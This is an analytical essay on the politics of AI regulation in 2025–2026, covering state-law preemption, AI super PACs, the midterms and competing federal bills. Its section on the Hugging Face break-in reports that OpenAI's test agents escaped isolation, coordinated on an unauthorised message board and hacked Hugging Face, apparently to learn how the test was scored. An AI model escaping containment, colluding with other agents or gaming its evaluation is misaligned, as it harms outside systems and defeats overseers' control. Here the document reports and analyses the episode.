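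The ban's opponents had very different reasons. Attorneys general from both parties and Republican governors were defending their states' powers. Musicians in Tennessee wanted to keep a state law against AI imitations of their voices. Child-safety groups, trade unions, campaigners against catastrophic risk and the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon also opposed the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed to a compromise ban of five years, but after many of these opponents objected, she abandoned it within about a day and proposed removing the ban altogether.

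The margin exaggerates the opponents' strength, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. Still, a theory in which the richest industry gets its way predicts at least a partial ban. The outcome also fits poorly with a theory in which the winning narrative selects the policy, because the winners never agreed on a narrative. They had different interests that a single vote could protect, and they were defending existing policy, which Baumgartner and colleagues found much easier than changing it.

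These allies could not agree on what Congress should do instead. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes narrower bills with support from both parties and broader ones that divided them over preemption, or whether a federal law should override state laws. That month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Preemption returned in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to ArcaMax, it would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI. In exchange, it would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

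Few people liked the bill's exchange of a federal framework for preemption of state law. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Some critics shared the sponsors' diagnosis but still opposed their bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but rejected preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock called the bill the best federal framework proposed so far, but a net loss as written because of how much state law it would override.

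### Buying a friendlier Congress

After the Senate vote, some investors and executives tried to change which lawmakers would vote next time. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that had about $100 million and supported light regulation under a single set of national rules. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes its aims as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who promote them. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among the largest donors.

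A rival network, Public First, favours stronger safeguards and is backed by Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that none of it was spent on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million.

The two networks fought hardest over New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

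The side that spent almost twice as much lost, as one might expect from the weak link between money and success in the lobbying data. Leading the Future defeated its target, but the candidate who won instead was not an opponent of regulation. The campaign may still have deterred state legislators, who can now see that sponsoring an AI law may make them targets, but election results cannot show how many.

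Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's largest outlay in a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, the Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

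Committees like these can still advertise high win rates, because they give money to candidates who are certain to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future imitated. Fairshake said it had backed the winner in about 92 per cent of its races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. According to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), the crypto and AI committees together lost nine of their twelve competitive general-election races that had been called by the morning after the vote, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

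However, most of that money came from crypto, and Democrats won control of Congress that night. Republicans in close races tended to lose regardless of who paid for their advertisements, including those Public First supported. The results are good evidence that money could not protect candidates in a bad year for their party, but much weaker evidence of how much it would have helped them in an ordinary year.

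Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Electricity bills and land use are material grievances that people can have without any theory of what advanced AI might do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The federal government's attitude had started to change before the summer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Bullock describes a remarkable shift among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national-security risks. In early June, an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess new frontier models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s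 stance*).

This is fairly good evidence that learning something new can change policy when the industry's money and importance stay about the same. But the officials had learned that their own computer systems were easier to attack, so a materialist could say that their beliefs changed only because their circumstances did.

In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An investigation published in August by METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

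Few people denied that the incident was serious, but there was disagreement about what had gone wrong. If OpenAI had been careless, the obvious remedy was to make it pay. If the problem was that outsiders could not see what any developer was doing, the remedy was audits. If nobody yet knew how to control such agents, the remedy was to slow down or stop. METR's findings fit all three readings, because agents that get around their isolation are evidence both that the isolation is poor and that the agents are hard to control. The table matches each reading with the proposal it best supports, although the proposals' sponsors did not all argue in these terms.

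| What went wrong | Remedy | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The industry had not yet organised its own controls | White House accord on self-regulation | Six companies signed in September |
| OpenAI did not take enough care | Lawsuit | California sued in November |
| Outsiders could not check the developers | FRONTIER Act: independent verification, no binding federal safety standards | Introduced, not passed |
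| Companies could release dangerous models without permission | MONITOR Act: approval before release | Introduced, not passed |
| Capabilities were growing faster than anyone could control them | SAFE AI Act: possible limits on the rate of growth | Discussion draft |

A single narrative might have won in September. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described increasingly urgent warnings from the industry and no hurry in Washington to act on them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed three rival proposals from senators: Kennedy's for a way to switch AI systems off, Bernie Sanders's for a ban on superintelligence, and Josh Hawley's safety bill. Senators expected none of them to advance. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had passed House committees over the summer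 but none had reached the floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed this to a lack of consensus and to Trump's continuing opposition to regulation.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators, and mentions possible future laws. Amodei called it "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

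On the same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). A constructivist would see this as an attempt to decide how people think about the technology. There is no sign yet that the order has changed anyone's mind about regulation.

### Who could act alone

The responses that went beyond a proposal were all ones that a single office could carry out without first assembling a majority. The president could invite six executives to the White House. California could sue, and did on 16 November, alleging in a complaint reported by the Los Angeles Times that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

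The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Bloomberg reported on the 4th. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can investigate under the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, which since August 2026 has let it evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts such tests outside the act. The outcome may therefore depend on a clause that legislators agreed on long before the hacks, as historical institutionalists would expect.

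Congress has to build a majority. By early December it had the three serious proposals in the table, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, with government evaluators inside the companies and liability for harm to third parties that a model's developers did not intend. It is also the only one with sponsors from both parties, though Celeste Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

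None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. The break-in, the election results and the opposition to the June draft all came within six months, and any of them may have caused the change.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight.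 Like the EU's early appeals to solidarity, the Paris Call was easy to sign because its loose terms postponed the burdens, yet several of the most important actors still did not sign.

It is too early to say that the break-in failed to produce a law. The Dodd–Frank Act came 22 months after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, and by December 2026 fewer than five months had passed since the break-in. The White House has also begun to tighten its voluntary approach. Hashim and colleagues report that it has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

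### Investment, China and a divided industry

Lindblom would attribute the gentle American response to the government's dependence on AI investment. Trump has promised not to "stifle" the technology. The vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

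But the dependence may be smaller than news coverage has made it seem. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had so far raised American output by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effects of the stock-market boom. The threat would also take effect more slowly than the one banks posed in 2008. When banks fail, other firms can lose their credit within days, whereas if a developer delays a new model, customers still have the old one. A rule about testing models need not reduce data-centre construction at all.

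Towns and counties have rejected data centre investment. A data centre brings construction work but few permanent jobs, and its neighbours may worry about noise and power bills. Local politicians therefore have little to fear from Lindblom's recoil. Structural power over AI policy seems to operate mostly at the national level, where the gains in growth and share prices appear.

Rivalry with China gives the companies a second source of structural power, because a government that wants to stay ahead needs them to keep advancing. Like the force of the banks' warning about lending, this power depends on what officials believe. It works only if they think a particular rule would slow American developers enough to matter. That is plausible for a licence that takes months to get, but hard to believe of a requirement to publish a document the company has already written.

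Fear of China helps developers resist safety rules, but it can also hurt a chipmaker that wants to sell abroad. In the first week of December, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at congressional hearings about allegations that the company's chips had been diverted to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Huang claimed he had not known of any diversion.

An explanation based on business interests also has to specify which company's interests. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive company when senators from both parties negotiated a bill in September. At the time, its president was a leading donor to the network fighting state laws. In early December he and Altman published a call for standards that would keep people "in control of the future". These positions are consistent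 if OpenAI wants one fairly mild federal law instead of many state laws, but the claim that the industry wants no regulation does little to explain them.

If corporate requests decided policy, the appeals for regulation in September should have had more effect. Critics can reply that public appeals commit companies to little, that the companies were asking for different things, and that their lobbyists may have been asking for something else. Trump and his advisers may also have disliked regulation more than some of the companies did. In that case the beliefs of a few people in office mattered, much as Schuman's and Mollet's did in France.

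### Do warnings about AI serve the companies?

Marc Andreessen made a well-known version of this charge in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed an old comparison with American Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers profited from the ban. He cast sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists, and executives who would gain from rules that keep out competitors as the bootleggers. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a similar argument about licensing that year, and in 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture" through fear.

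Critics on the left share the suspicion. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that warnings about hypothetical superhuman systems distract from what companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. The survey experiments found little such distraction among the public, but this may not hold for legislators, who have less time to spare than survey participants.

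California's record partly answers the claim that large companies use warnings of catastrophe to shut out rivals. SB 1047, the bill most focused on catastrophic risk, exempted models that were cheaper to train, the kind most new competitors start with. Large companies trying to shut out rivals should have supported some version of the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Some of the best-known people giving these warnings also have no company to protect. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

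This leaves open a subtler version of the charge, that companies may be unable to invent the risk but still able to influence which remedy people attach to it. In 2023 Altman asked for licences, which suit large firms with many lawyers. Anthropic supported SB 53, which required practices it already followed. The White House accord, a response to the industry's worst safety failures so far, called for the companies to police themselves. Warnings also don't seem to frighten investors much. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

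None of this shows that the warnings are false, since the carmakers who gained from cleaner petrol were right that it cut pollution. Andreessen's argument also applies to him, because he has invested heavily in AI and put $25 million into the campaign against state regulation.

### Too few cases

These seven or eight episodes are closer to one long fight than to separate tests. Wiener wrote SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047, and Hochul amended the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53. Leading the Future appeared less than two months after the 99–1 vote. The same few companies, politicians and campaign groups take part in nearly every case, and a growing dislike of AI could explain several of the later outcomes.

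Eight overlapping cases may provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones. A worthless theory with an even chance of fitting each case would fit all of eight independent cases once in 256 tries, but all of three once in eight. Advocates and reporters also wrote most of the accounts soon after the events, before any archives had opened, so there is little of the private evidence that helped Parsons.

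### What AI strategists advise

AI strategists, who plan how to influence laws and agreements on advanced AI, drew their own conclusions well before any incident could test them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would make everyone accept that very powerful AI was close. He cited an experiment in which students filled in forms while smoke entered the room. Three quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In his account, a fire alarm helps more by making it socially safe to leave than by informing people. Culpepper and Lee describe scandals in almost the same way, as moments when people discover that others are angry too.

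The break-in partly supports Yudkowsky. Even the company responsible called it a warning shot, yet Congress had not passed a law by December. But his essay was about whether people would agree that the danger was near, and by that autumn many did, though they had not settled on what to do about it.

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, addressed that problem in *Orphaned Policies* (2025). He argued that AI governance had too many researchers and too few advocates, so nobody was turning good ideas into detailed proposals and pressing them on decision-makers. Friedman had given economists similar advice about the ideas "lying around".

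The events of 2026 are a reasonable test of this advice because a draft was already available. Obernolte and Trahan published theirs in early June, weeks before the break-in. On 23 July they and four colleagues from both parties introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, called seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject. Preparation also influenced the content. In an endorsement published by Capitol Releases, Fathom, which had been promoting independent verification of AI systems, praised the bill for taking that approach. The MONITOR Act relies on independent verifiers too. Having a text ready affected what legislators proposed but did not bring their proposals to a vote.

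Other strategists gave finding allies priority over choosing messages. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction face the same opponents, companies whose profits depend on building more powerful models quickly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute put a similar view into practice with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement gives almost no reasons for the prohibition, so Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, could both sign it.

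Anton Leicht, who writes on the politics of AI, disagreed in *Don't Build an AI Safety Movement* (2025). Leicht feared that safety advocates who recruited a mass following would lose control of its demands to people with other grievances, and might turn a technical issue into a partisan one. The data-centre votes give this some support. A ban on local construction may please the neighbours without making a model safer, since the developer can build elsewhere.

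The 99–1 vote is the best evidence for broad alliances, but those allies only had to agree on what they opposed. To pass a law, an alliance must also be able to make trades, and many companies and Republicans most want preemption in return. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act omits preemption and no longer has Obernolte's name on it, although he and Trahan are still talking. Hashim and colleagues do not connect these two facts. If they are connected, the allies who have protected state laws since 2025 have also made it harder to win the Republican votes a federal law would need.
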